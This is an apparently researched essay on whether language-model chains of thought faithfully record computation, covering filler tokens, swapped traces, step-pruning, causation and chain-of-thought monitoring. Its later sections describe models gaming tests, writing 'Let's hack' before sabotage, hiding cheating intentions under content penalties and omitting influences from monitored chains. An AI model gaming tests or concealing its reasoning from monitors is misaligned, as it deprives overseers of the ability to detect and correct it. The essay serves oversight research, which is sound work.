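Some large models now benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right, which rose to 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Meaningless Latin text worked equally well. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, the model got 90.6% right, so filler gave about 13% of the improvement that written reasoning did.

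The effect varies between models and tasks. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with counting as filler. These are five of them:

| Model | Nested arithmetic: no filler | With filler | 4-digit multiplication: no filler | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
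| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

An accuracy gain doesn't prove that the model worked on the problem while processing the filler. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained when Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from attending to any earlier text, including the question. Filler can also hurt accuracy, which fell to nearly zero when lists of animals or fruits made Qwen3.5-397B abandon the required answer format.

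### What the activations contain

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides stronger evidence of hidden calculation. It uses the logit lens, which converts activations from partway through the model into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. This shows which words or numbers the activations make most likely at that point.

One task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the first number was most visible at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still visible but the sum was not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

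Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the answer depended on these activations. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored keys and values of the dots from the first question's run into the second's. On average, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carried information specific to the question, and the model used it, although the rest of the prompt usually outweighed it.

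Filler helped most on systems of equations, where it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. When Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words, it wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. On those problems, its accuracy was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting.

### Traces from the wrong problem

A model can benefit from false text as well as from meaningless dots. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a trace and the correct path. The trace recorded how A*, a standard search algorithm, explored the maze, so software could check every operation in it. For some models, the researchers paired each maze with the trace from a different maze.

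This table shows accuracy on new mazes of the kind used in training. Wilson mazes have no loops, and Searchformer-style mazes have randomly placed walls.

| Training examples | Wilson mazes | Searchformer-style mazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% (trained on Wilson mazes) |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped trace and path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving. They still did far better than models trained on paths alone, and at least as well as those trained on correct traces. The irrelevant trace may have served as filler, or learning to write traces may have taught the models something about mazes in general. Making a model trained on swapped traces answer without a trace would help distinguish these explanations.

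Swapped traces did much worse on long arithmetic problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems with known dependencies between the quantities. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and a model that always answers zero gets about 15% right.

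| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The swapped models solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. Irrelevant text was therefore no substitute for a real solution on longer problems. The mazes may have been different because a maze solver writes its path one move at a time and can do some of the work in the answer itself, while an iGSM answer is a single number.

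Light shuffling didn't reduce accuracy, even though none of the shuffled traces passed the checks. The models could evidently use text that was no longer a valid solution, as long as enough of the relevant content remained.

### An invalid trace can still be accurate

Even the iGSM model trained on correct traces produced invalid ones. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and over half of these traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

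A trace can fail this check and still accurately describe the computation, so 31.6% isn't necessarily the share of traces that misdescribed it. Suppose two quantities both equal 21, and the solution should use the first. A trace that uses the second reaches the same number but fails the check. If the model also used the second quantity, the trace accurately records a mistake. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure whether a trace is a faithful record.

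The maze check is also very strict, because a single bad operation makes the whole trace invalid. On the longest problems that Valmeekam and colleagues tested, only 51.8% of correct paths came with a valid trace. A trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 operations. If errors were independent, an error rate of one in 1,300 operations would produce this result, so most of the text could still be correct.

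The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to explain this way. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further by rewarding correct solutions. The accuracy of the model trained on correct Searchformer-style traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its traces that were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on Wilson mazes showed no such fall. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make the traces less reliable, but doesn't always.

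### Wrong accounts and missing causes

To show that a model's account of its method is wrong, researchers need independent evidence of what the model did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

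The model gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation wasn't part of a chain that led to 95. The study therefore doesn't show how often steps in a chain misdescribe the computation, but it shows that a model can calculate correctly by one method and describe another. If the same description appeared in a chain, a later step could use the 95 even though the description was false.

Researchers use hints to look for causes of an answer that the chain leaves out. They add something to the prompt that favours a particular answer, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether the chain mentions the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models gave plausible explanations that omitted biasing features in the worked examples they had been shown. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2025. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, those models acknowledged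 the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time in many settings, but much more often in some.

The written steps can all be true even if they don't mention a hint the model used. For example, a model might use the hint to choose an answer and then carry out a real calculation to check it. The chain would be incomplete, and it would also be misleading if it presented the calculation as the reason for the choice. Deleting steps can't show whether a chain is misleading or only incomplete, because the hint stays in the prompt whichever steps are deleted.

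### Stored state instead of explanation

Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, as well as a whiteboard, to illustrate their view of a chain as stored state. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number after the first can be calculated from the earlier ones. A program could add numbers to a list until it reached 42. The list would contain every intermediate result, but not the formula.

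The list could also be incomplete or written in a code. A program that calculated two numbers in each pass but wrote down only the second would leave 1, 5, 42. Another program could add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract 10 whenever it read one back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still correctly report the answer as 42, but a reader who took the list literally would be wrong about every number.

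These examples prove that text can be useful without explaining how a program works, though they don't show how often language models write such text. Levy and colleagues state as fact that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, but the studies they cite support the weaker claim that the text isn't reliably faithful. Some steps may both store state and accurately describe the computation.

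Levy and colleagues also suggest why the two might often coincide, though they leave open whether this is true. Models learn from so much ordinary language that using words in their usual sense may be easier for them than developing a private code.

Brauer and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether the written steps describe the computation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its solutions to systems of equations, each intermediate value became visible in the activations just before the model wrote it. This is partly inevitable because a model about to write 408 must give those digits a high probability. The timing is more informative. With filler dots instead of written steps, the values appeared across the dots in the order the model normally computes them in a single pass. With written steps, the calculation seems to have followed the order of the text, at least for this model and task.

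If a chain is stored state, its intermediate results are more trustworthy than its descriptions of method. Later steps of the pens chain may need 408, but they don't depend on whether the model multiplied 17 by 24, added partial products or remembered the answer.

### What people infer from a chain

People who read a chain also have to work out which steps depended on which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people do this, using chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school mathematics problems.

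The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the next sentence again, always choosing the most likely token. If the sentence's meaning changed substantially, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. They then gave 80 people 50 questions, each with four earlier sentences to choose from, exactly one of which was a cause. The participants also saw how the new sentence would begin without that cause.

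Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). Technical education and experience with AI made no significant difference.

One of the questions suggests a less dramatic reading of these scores. In its problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", rather than the more obvious earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. With the "Hmm" sentence removed, the model instead began "So first, maybe I should find ...".

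Deleting the sentence about the length had no such effect, perhaps because the problem also gives the length. Such redundancy makes single deletions misleading. The participants may have understood where the 60 came from but failed to guess which deletion would change what the model wrote next. The model always chose the most likely token, which makes the effect of a deletion harder to guess because a tiny change in probability can lead to a different sentence.

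Scores also differed between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's chains, noticeably better than chance, and 20.9% on Qwen3's, worse than chance. The study is good evidence that people can't predict the effects of small edits by reading a chain, but it doesn't test whether they misunderstand the calculation in it.

### Problems that need written steps

The best argument for taking chains of thought seriously comes from Korbak and colleagues. A model has limited depth, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

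Pfau and colleagues connect this argument to formal results by Merrill and Sabharwal. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, even as the input grows, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The gates can count how many of their inputs are on. (The result assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.)

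Adding dots doesn't take the model beyond this class if the number of dots is at most a power of the input's length, because the circuit gets wider but its depth stays fixed. With written steps, the result of one pass becomes part of the input to the next, so a transformer with a long enough chain can solve problems thought to lie outside TC⁰.

Tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles is one such problem. A model with a chain of thought can write the new order after every shuffle. Pfau and colleagues say that a transformer can't solve this kind of problem without extra tokens. It is proven that such a transformer is limited to TC⁰, but the claim that the cups problem lies outside TC⁰ depends on the conjecture that a larger class, NC¹, contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't.

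The theory also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so we can't tell from it when a real model needs to write out steps. Ten rounds of combining shuffles in pairs reduce 1,024 shuffles to one. A model with dozens of layers might be able to do those rounds without writing, if it had learned how. The iGSM results are more useful here because an actual model failed on problems with 15 operations when its text was irrelevant and succeeded when the text was relevant.

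A person may not be able to read intermediate results even when they must pass through the text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), for example, introduces abstract tokens for reasoning in place of ordinary language. The case for readable chains therefore depends on training as well as on depth. If a model learned to calculate from human text and its training doesn't reward a different code, the obvious way for it to store 408 is to write "408".

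Some evidence suggests that chains reveal the model's computation on hard problems. Boppana and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 worked on graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable in the text at about the same rate as in the activations. The evaluator METR argued in August 2025 that chains can be highly informative even when they are incomplete.

This is compatible with the results on hints. A hint that names the answer requires no calculation, so the model can use it without mentioning it. If using the hint required a long calculation, some of that calculation would probably have to appear in the chain. A model's failure to mention a simple hint is therefore only weak evidence that it could hide a long piece of reasoning.

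However, models differ in how much they can do without writing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of Greenblatt's competition problems with neither a chain of thought nor filler, while GPT-4.1 solved 20%. A step that one model has to write may therefore be optional for a stronger one. The argument from depth gives no reason to expect optional steps to be accurate.

### Translating activations into text

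Researchers can try to read work that doesn't appear in the chain directly from the activations. Brauer and colleagues did this without specifying in advance what to look for. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the model's layers, subtracted the tokens common to all examples, and kept the 50 tokens that stood out most. They then used a language model to guess from this list what the first model had been calculating.

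On problems that the first model had answered correctly, the second model's top two guesses included the hidden values in 82% to 94% of cases. Without the second model, the values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. When the researchers replaced the true values in the list with random numbers, the success rate on two-fact sums fell from 82% to 39% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90% to 28% for Kimi K2. The guesses therefore relied heavily on information in the activations, but the second model could sometimes work out the values from the surrounding words.

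These tasks suited the method unusually well, because each hidden value was a number or a name. Brauer and colleagues warn that the method can miss anything the model doesn't represent in a form close to its vocabulary. A plan or an intention, for example, may have no single matching word.

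## From removable steps to conclusions about the record

Pruning experiments measure whether a model still answers correctly, but people also cite them as evidence of how the model reasoned. Getting from the measurement to that conclusion takes four inferences:

1. Accuracy survives pruning.
2. So the deleted steps were not needed.
3. So they did nothing in the original run.
4. So the kept steps are how the model reached its answer.
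5. So the full chain is not a faithful record.

Papers reach different claims in this sequence. Li and colleagues conclude that most low-entropy steps are redundant, which is claim 2. Nikankin and colleagues write that finding the important steps determines "which steps actually drive the answer", which is close to claim 4. Zhao and colleagues mostly alter steps rather than delete them. They find that many steps have little effect and infer that chains "cannot be fully trusted as their true computation process", which is a version of claim 5.

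### The same accuracy, different answers

Claim 1 is roughly true, though Li and colleagues' largest runs showed a small but consistent loss in accuracy. On easy questions, accuracy holds up because the model hardly needs its chain. But accuracy is an average over many questions, and the later claims are about single chains. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with both full and pruned chains, it may have given the same answers both times. It may also have got 15 of the original 80 wrong and 15 others right, in which case pruning changed the outcome on 30 questions.

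For a study of the original run, a better measure than accuracy would be how often each pruned chain leads to the same answer as the full chain, even when that answer is wrong. Accuracy rises when the full chain led to a wrong answer and the pruned chain leads to the right one, even though the kept steps failed to reproduce the original answer.

### What "not needed" depends on

A model can answer from a pruned chain by finding the deleted result in another step or by redoing the work. Deleting S2 from the pens chain leaves 408 in S3 and S4. If all three steps are deleted, the model may multiply 17 by 24 in its layers or in the solution it writes before its answer. Either way, the correct answer doesn't show that the model could answer without the product.

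A defender of claim 2 can reply that it doesn't matter where the model gets the product. If it can work out 408 again whenever it has to, it didn't need to write S2. This is a good reply for a developer who wants to cut costs, provided they count the tokens the model uses to redo the work. A strict limit on answer length prevents most of this recomputation, and a low no-reasoning floor shows that the model couldn't have answered from the question alone.

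Deleting many steps together also partly answers the objection about substitutes. If deleting a whole set of steps doesn't change the answer, the substitute must be in the remaining steps, the question or new computation.

Claim 2 therefore holds only in a limited form. This model didn't need the deleted set of steps, given the steps that were kept and the computation it could still do. Two sets of steps can each be unnecessary only because the other is kept. If a chain solves an equation by algebra and then again by trying values, the model can do without either solution as long as the other is kept. A researcher who deletes only the algebra will find that it was unnecessary, and can easily forget that this result depends on keeping the trial values.

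### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Inferring that a reasoning step did nothing from the fact that it was not needed raises an old problem in the philosophy of causation. In 1973 David Lewis proposed a counterfactual analysis of causation. In its simplest form, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Two kinds of case are a problem for this test.

In overdetermination, two rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would have broken with only one of them, whichever it was, so by the simple test neither rock broke it. In pre-emption, one rock breaks the window and another flies through the empty frame a moment later. Without the first rock, the second would have broken the window, but the first is plainly the one that did.

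If S4 takes its 408 from both S2 and S3, this is overdetermination. If S4 takes it from S2 and would have used S3 only if S2 were missing, S2 pre-empts S3. Deleting either step alone leaves the answer at 350 in both cases, so both steps score zero on the test, even when S4 used S2 and not S3.

Ned Hall argued in 2004 that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. If a second rock would have broken the window anyway, the break doesn't depend on the first rock, but the first rock still produced it. Deleting a reasoning step tests whether the answer depends on that step. Whether the chain records how the model got its answer is mostly a question about production, so finding that the answer stays the same after a deletion can't settle it.

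Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's remedy is to hold fixed what actually happened along the other route. In the window case, the second rock never touched the glass. If that is held fixed and the first throw is removed, the window stays whole, so the first throw counts as a cause. The matching experiment on the pens chain would block attention from S4 to S3, to hold fixed that S4 took nothing from S3, and then change the stored activations of S2. If S4 no longer produces 408, S2 was a cause.

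But the researcher first has to know that S4 took nothing from S3. Blocking S3 alone can't establish this, because the answer would also stay the same under overdetermination. Attention suppression has the same weakness as Bogdan and colleagues use it, because it blocks one sentence at a time. The second half of the True-Thinking Score tests a step while competing steps are corrupted, but it also credits a spare step, because the answer depends on the spare once S2 is wrong.

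A deleted step may also have led the model to write the steps that a researcher keeps. Lewis handled some cases of pre-emption by tracing dependence one link at a time, and the same approach works here. The answer depends on S4, and S4 may have depended on S2 when the model wrote it, even if the model can now reach the same answer without S2.

The best reply to this is to resample from just before the step, which tests claim 3 much better than pruning does. But resampling still measures dependence, so a step can score zero if the model would have replaced it with another.

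### How little a null result proves

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula that shows how wide this gap is. They study facts in the prompt rather than steps in the chain. Let p₁₁ be the rate at which a model gives a certain answer when the prompt includes a fact, and p₀₁ the rate when it doesn't. Then

R = max(0, p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

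is the smallest share of those answers that the fact must have influenced. Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction. The formula assumes that the other ways of reaching the answer work no better when the fact is present.

If a model gives the answer 60% of the time with the fact and 45% without it, R is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The fact influenced at least a quarter of the answers, but it may have influenced all of them, including many that the model would otherwise have reached by another route. Bürger and colleagues stress that this kind of experiment can't show whether the fact influenced any particular response.

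The same reasoning applies to a step. If a model answers 350 in 95% of continuations both with and without S2, R is zero, but S2 could have influenced any share of the answers, from none to all. The only part of claim 3 that still holds is that the step made no net difference to how often the model reached the answer.

### Several remainders, and sometimes none

Claim 4 would not follow even if the deleted steps did nothing. It assumes that something in the chain produced the answer, so if the deleted steps didn't, the kept ones must have. But the model may have taken the answer straight from the question. Low accuracy without a chain makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out for a model that still gets the answer right one time in five.

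A second obstacle is that one chain can contain several sufficient sets, and under claim 4 each would be a different account of the same run. Nikankin and colleagues kept only the opening stretch of each chain, partly to avoid text with "multiple redundant sufficient subsequences", but their results suggest that many of these stretches still had more than one.

Researchers who explain other kinds of model met both problems years earlier. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues used input reduction, repeatedly removing the least important word from a model's input for as long as its prediction stayed the same. When they reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the word "did", a model that answered questions about a passage still gave its original answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

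The model could still pick a likely answer from the passage with almost no question to guide it, so its answer to "did" doesn't show that it had originally ignored the other words. Similarly, a model given a pruned chain still has the problem in its prompt. Feng and colleagues traced the effect to models being overconfident on inputs unlike any they had trained on. After the researchers trained the models to be less certain about reduced inputs, the words that survived reduction made more sense to people. Which words survived had therefore depended partly on how the model treated strange text.

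Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What Made You Do This?*, addressed the second problem by searching for more than one sufficient input subset. A sufficient input subset is a small part of an input that leads a model to the same decision when everything else is masked. After finding one, they set it aside and searched the rest of the input for another. The resulting subsets don't overlap, and each is enough by itself to produce the decision. Someone who stopped after the first search would have correctly identified a sufficient subset, but would have no reason to call it the explanation.

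A defender of claim 4 can point to limits in the comparison with chains. The model wrote the kept steps itself, they usually form readable sentences, and Nikankin and colleagues require the shortened text to be a fairly natural continuation of the problem. "Did" would be unlikely to pass such a test. These facts make it more plausible that the model treats the pruned chain like normal reasoning, but they don't help to choose between two pruned chains that are both readable.

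A weaker, useful version of claim 4 is that the kept steps contain enough for this model to reach the answer. Pruning shows which ways of reaching the answer are available to the model, but not which one it used.

### Redundant entries in a true record

Claim 5 adds a different kind of mistake. A record is faithful if it accurately describes what happened, including any wasted effort. If a scientist took the same measurement three times, a notebook that lists all three is more faithful than one that lists it once, even though a single entry would support the same conclusion. Similarly, if a model actually works out a product twice, a chain that shows both calculations describes the run better than a pruned one.

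A model can also depend on a step that misdescribes its work, so whether a step can be removed doesn't show whether it is true.

However, a chain of thought also presents some steps as reasons for others. When a model writes "check" and then "so the answer is 350", a reader will take the answer to rest partly on the check. If the check had no influence, the reader is misled about how well supported the answer is, even if every line is true. Zhao and colleagues likewise worry that inspecting steps that don't affect the answer may give a misleading view of the computation.

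This reply works only if the step had no influence, which is claim 3, and pruning doesn't establish that. Pruning does justify warning readers not to treat the length of a chain, or the number of checks in it, as a measure of how much support the answer had.

### A check that passes

The reply is least convincing for checks, because a check that finds no error is supposed to leave the answer alone. S3 in the pens chain reads "check: 340 + 68 = 408", and at least three different runs could lie behind those words:

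- **Working check:** the model did the addition and would have changed its answer if the sum had disagreed with S2.
- **Ignored check:** the model did the addition but would have used the product from S2 whatever the sum was.
- **Copied check:** the model took 408 from S2 and added nothing.

The product in S2 is right in all three runs, so the answer is 350 with or without S3. The runs differ only in what would have happened if S2 had been wrong. To find out, a researcher can change the 408 in S2 to 405, which makes the answer 347 for a model that follows the error. The researcher can then continue in two ways, which give different information.

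| Test | Working check | Ignored check | Copied check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete S3 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Put 405 in S2, keep S3 as written, ask for the answer | 350 | 347 | 350 or 347 |
| Put 405 in S2, let the model write S3 and the rest | S3 finds 408; answer 350 | S3 finds 408; answer 347 | S3 repeats 405; answer 347 |

Zhao and colleagues use the test in the second row. In one of their two examples, the model gives a wrong answer despite a correct check. In the other, it follows the check and recovers from its error. The test therefore distinguishes checks that affect the answer from those that the model ignores.

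This test can't identify a copied check, because the researcher keeps S3 as written and so gives the model a correct sum that it may never have worked out. If the model then answers 350, that shows it can use a correct line of text, but not that it would have produced that line after making a mistake.

The test in the third row fills this gap by making the model write the check again. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* uses a similar method, corrupting a step and letting the model rewrite everything after it, though not specifically to study checks. The result of such a test would still depend on which error is planted. The product of 17 and 24 has to end in 8, so 405 is easy to catch. The model's own slip, such as 418, may be harder to catch, because whatever caused it could also affect the check. The fairest test would collect the model's own wrong products and count how often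 its next check corrects them.

Pruning can badly undervalue a check. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the model gets the product wrong 100 times and corrects 90 of these errors by checking. Checking then raises the number of correct answers from 900 to 990. Deleting S3 from the finished chains changes nothing in the 900 runs where S2 was right. It also changes little in the 90 runs where S3 corrected an error, because S4 already subtracts 58 from the corrected product and states 350. Pruning therefore scores S3 at about zero in all 990 successful chains, although the model would have failed in 90 of them without checking.

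Nikankin and colleagues select only successful chains, which leaves out the cases where a check would have mattered but failed. They also drop the text after the point where the model can first give its answer, and describe verification there as trivially removable. That is reasonable when searching for the shortest sufficient set of steps, but it does not show that verification has no function.

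### What someone overseeing a model needs

Pruning doesn't measure whether a step reveals misconduct. Suppose a coding agent writes "the tests only use three inputs, so I'll return those results directly", and then does so. For the person overseeing the agent, that sentence is the most important one in the chain, because it shows that the agent planned to game the tests. But deleting it from the finished chain doesn't change the code, so it would count as removable under a score based on the final output. It might also count as removable under step entropy, if the model was certain to write it.

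Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain doesn't have to represent all of a model's reasoning to be useful for oversight. They mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. They give two reasons to expect such admissions. Some tasks are too hard to do without writing out part of the plan. On easier tasks, models may still tend to write down what they are doing.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a more exact requirement, that whenever a model takes a misaligned action that requires reasoning, its chain must contain the incriminating reasoning in a form a monitor can read. The requirement doesn't apply to the other steps. A chain could be mostly repetition, with a dozen possible remainders after pruning, and still meet the requirement because one sentence contains the incriminating reasoning.

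The two reasons Korbak and colleagues give don't offer equal protection. If a model has to write its plan, a readable chain without one is evidence that the model had none. If the model merely tends to write its plans, an admission is still good evidence of misconduct, but a clean chain is weak evidence of safety. Getting the same answer after deleting steps from a clean chain wouldn't change the strength of that evidence.

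OpenAI's evaluations directly test whether a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's behavior. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets, along with code for their metric, g-mean², in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026). Bürger and colleagues sort the properties into three types: what influenced an answer, what steps the model took to reach it, and what the output is like, such as whether the code cheats.

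In its basic form, g-mean² is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. For tests of influence, the metric also accounts for cases where the model would have given the suspicious answer anyway. It doesn't measure whether the answer depended on any particular step.

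Monitorability can improve without the model relying more on its chain of thought. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked monitorability during reinforcement learning and found that it rose with some training data but not with others. The gains were associated with a narrower range of outputs and more attention to the prompt, rather than with greater reliance on the written reasoning.

### A necessary chain that leaves something out

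Bürger and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which a model needed its chain but the chain left out an influence on the answer. In their clearest case, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient, choosing from ten possible diagnoses. They removed one fact at a time, sampled chains with and without it, and had another model judge whether each chain actively used the fact. To make sure the chain was necessary, they kept only cases where the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a chain.

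The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field headed "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never gave either as a reason. Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the model could have added these influences at the end of its reasoning. They took chains written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer, leaving the activations for the chain unchanged. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the chain, although the text did not show it.

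This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a chain with no removable steps would be a complete account. Every sentence about the patient's hormone levels could be necessary, and the chain could still omit that the patient's sex affects how the model weighs them. The result is less of a problem for catching elaborate plans. A fact that shifts a diagnosis can have a small effect on each of many steps, but a plan to deceive someone usually takes a stretch of reasoning of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model has to devote enough consecutive passes to what the monitor is looking for. Their experiments don't test this, and they cover only harmless behavior in models with up to 31 billion parameters.

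### Pruning a chain and training a model to write less

Pruning a finished chain doesn't change the model's behavior, and an overseer can still read the original. The only danger is that someone discards the original or, to save money, gives the monitor only the pruned copy.

Training a model to write less changes the model. The longer chain is never written, so nobody can read it, and the model may also have stopped doing the work that the missing text would have described. In the example of the 1,000 runs, pruning the checks loses almost no correct answers, but training the model not to check could lose 90. Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues train models on pruned chains, so the models learn to write shorter chains themselves. If the pruning removes admissions because they don't affect the answer, the model may learn to leave them out. Both groups report accuracy and length after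 this training, but those measures wouldn't reveal such a change.

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that penalising length might lead a model to leave important steps out of its written reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first tests, which had mixed results. MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a penalty on chains above a certain length reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

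Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They trained two Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three kinds of pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed limit and rewards it only if the truncated version is correct. Responses that are already short feel no pressure.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
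- GLP, short for group length penalty, compares several responses to the same problem and favours the shorter correct ones.

Testing L1 at three target lengths gave 15 combinations of model and setting.

To measure faithfulness, they asked how much a chain helps other models predict what its author will do in a similar case. For example, the predictors see the model's answer and chain for one patient and guess its answer for a patient with a higher genetic risk. If a_no is the predictors' accuracy without the chain and a_cot their accuracy with it, the score is

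NSG = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no).

A chain that raises accuracy from 60% to 76% closes 40% of the gap to perfect prediction, so it scores 40%. After training, the score was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 combinations. The other four combinations show that a shorter chain doesn't always lose information.

| Model and method | Chain shorter by | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
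| Olmo 3 7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the drop in score came from the trained models answering less consistently when given the same question again, rather than from their chains. An explanation cannot help someone predict answers that vary at random. Changes in the score correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and more weakly with changes in length (0.46). Before training, Olmo 3 7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose levels and named glucose in its chains. After L1 training with the middle target, its chains still named glucose, but its answers no longer reliably depended on it, and its score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

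Whether this is a loss of faithfulness depends on the definition. The measure is closer to how useful a chain is for predicting the model. A chain could accurately describe one run of an erratic model and still score badly because it is a poor guide to the next run. The chains themselves also got somewhat worse. In pairs of cases where the model's answer changed, chains were already slightly misleading before training, and after training they lowered the predictors' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations.

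Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models information about a user's opinions and tested whether a monitor could tell from the chain that the information had changed the answer. With chains up to 70% shorter, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original model on g-mean². In a second test, they added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain option. Scores usually fell by 0.1 or less, except at L1's shortest target, where all three models lost more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

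The shortest chains hid the influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the misleading sentence, and the monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the mention but changed its role, and in 37% of such responses, up from 11%, the chain presented the colleagues' opinion as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on clinical grounds. A reader of these chains can see the colleagues' opinion and still not recognise it as the cause of the answer, which is the same kind of error as mistaking a copied check for a real one.

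These are fairly small models answering single questions, and it takes only a few words to disclose that a user's opinion influenced an answer. A page-long plan may lose more under heavy compression. Training for readable reasoning can also shorten it. The method in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), which aims at faithfulness, made chains more concise, with fewer phrases such as "wait" and "hold on". This makes the chains easier to follow, but they are a more accurate record of the reasoning only if the model also changes course less often.

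### Penalties on what a chain contains

Unlike a penalty on length, which leaves open what the model omits, a penalty on content gives it an incentive to omit particular things. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

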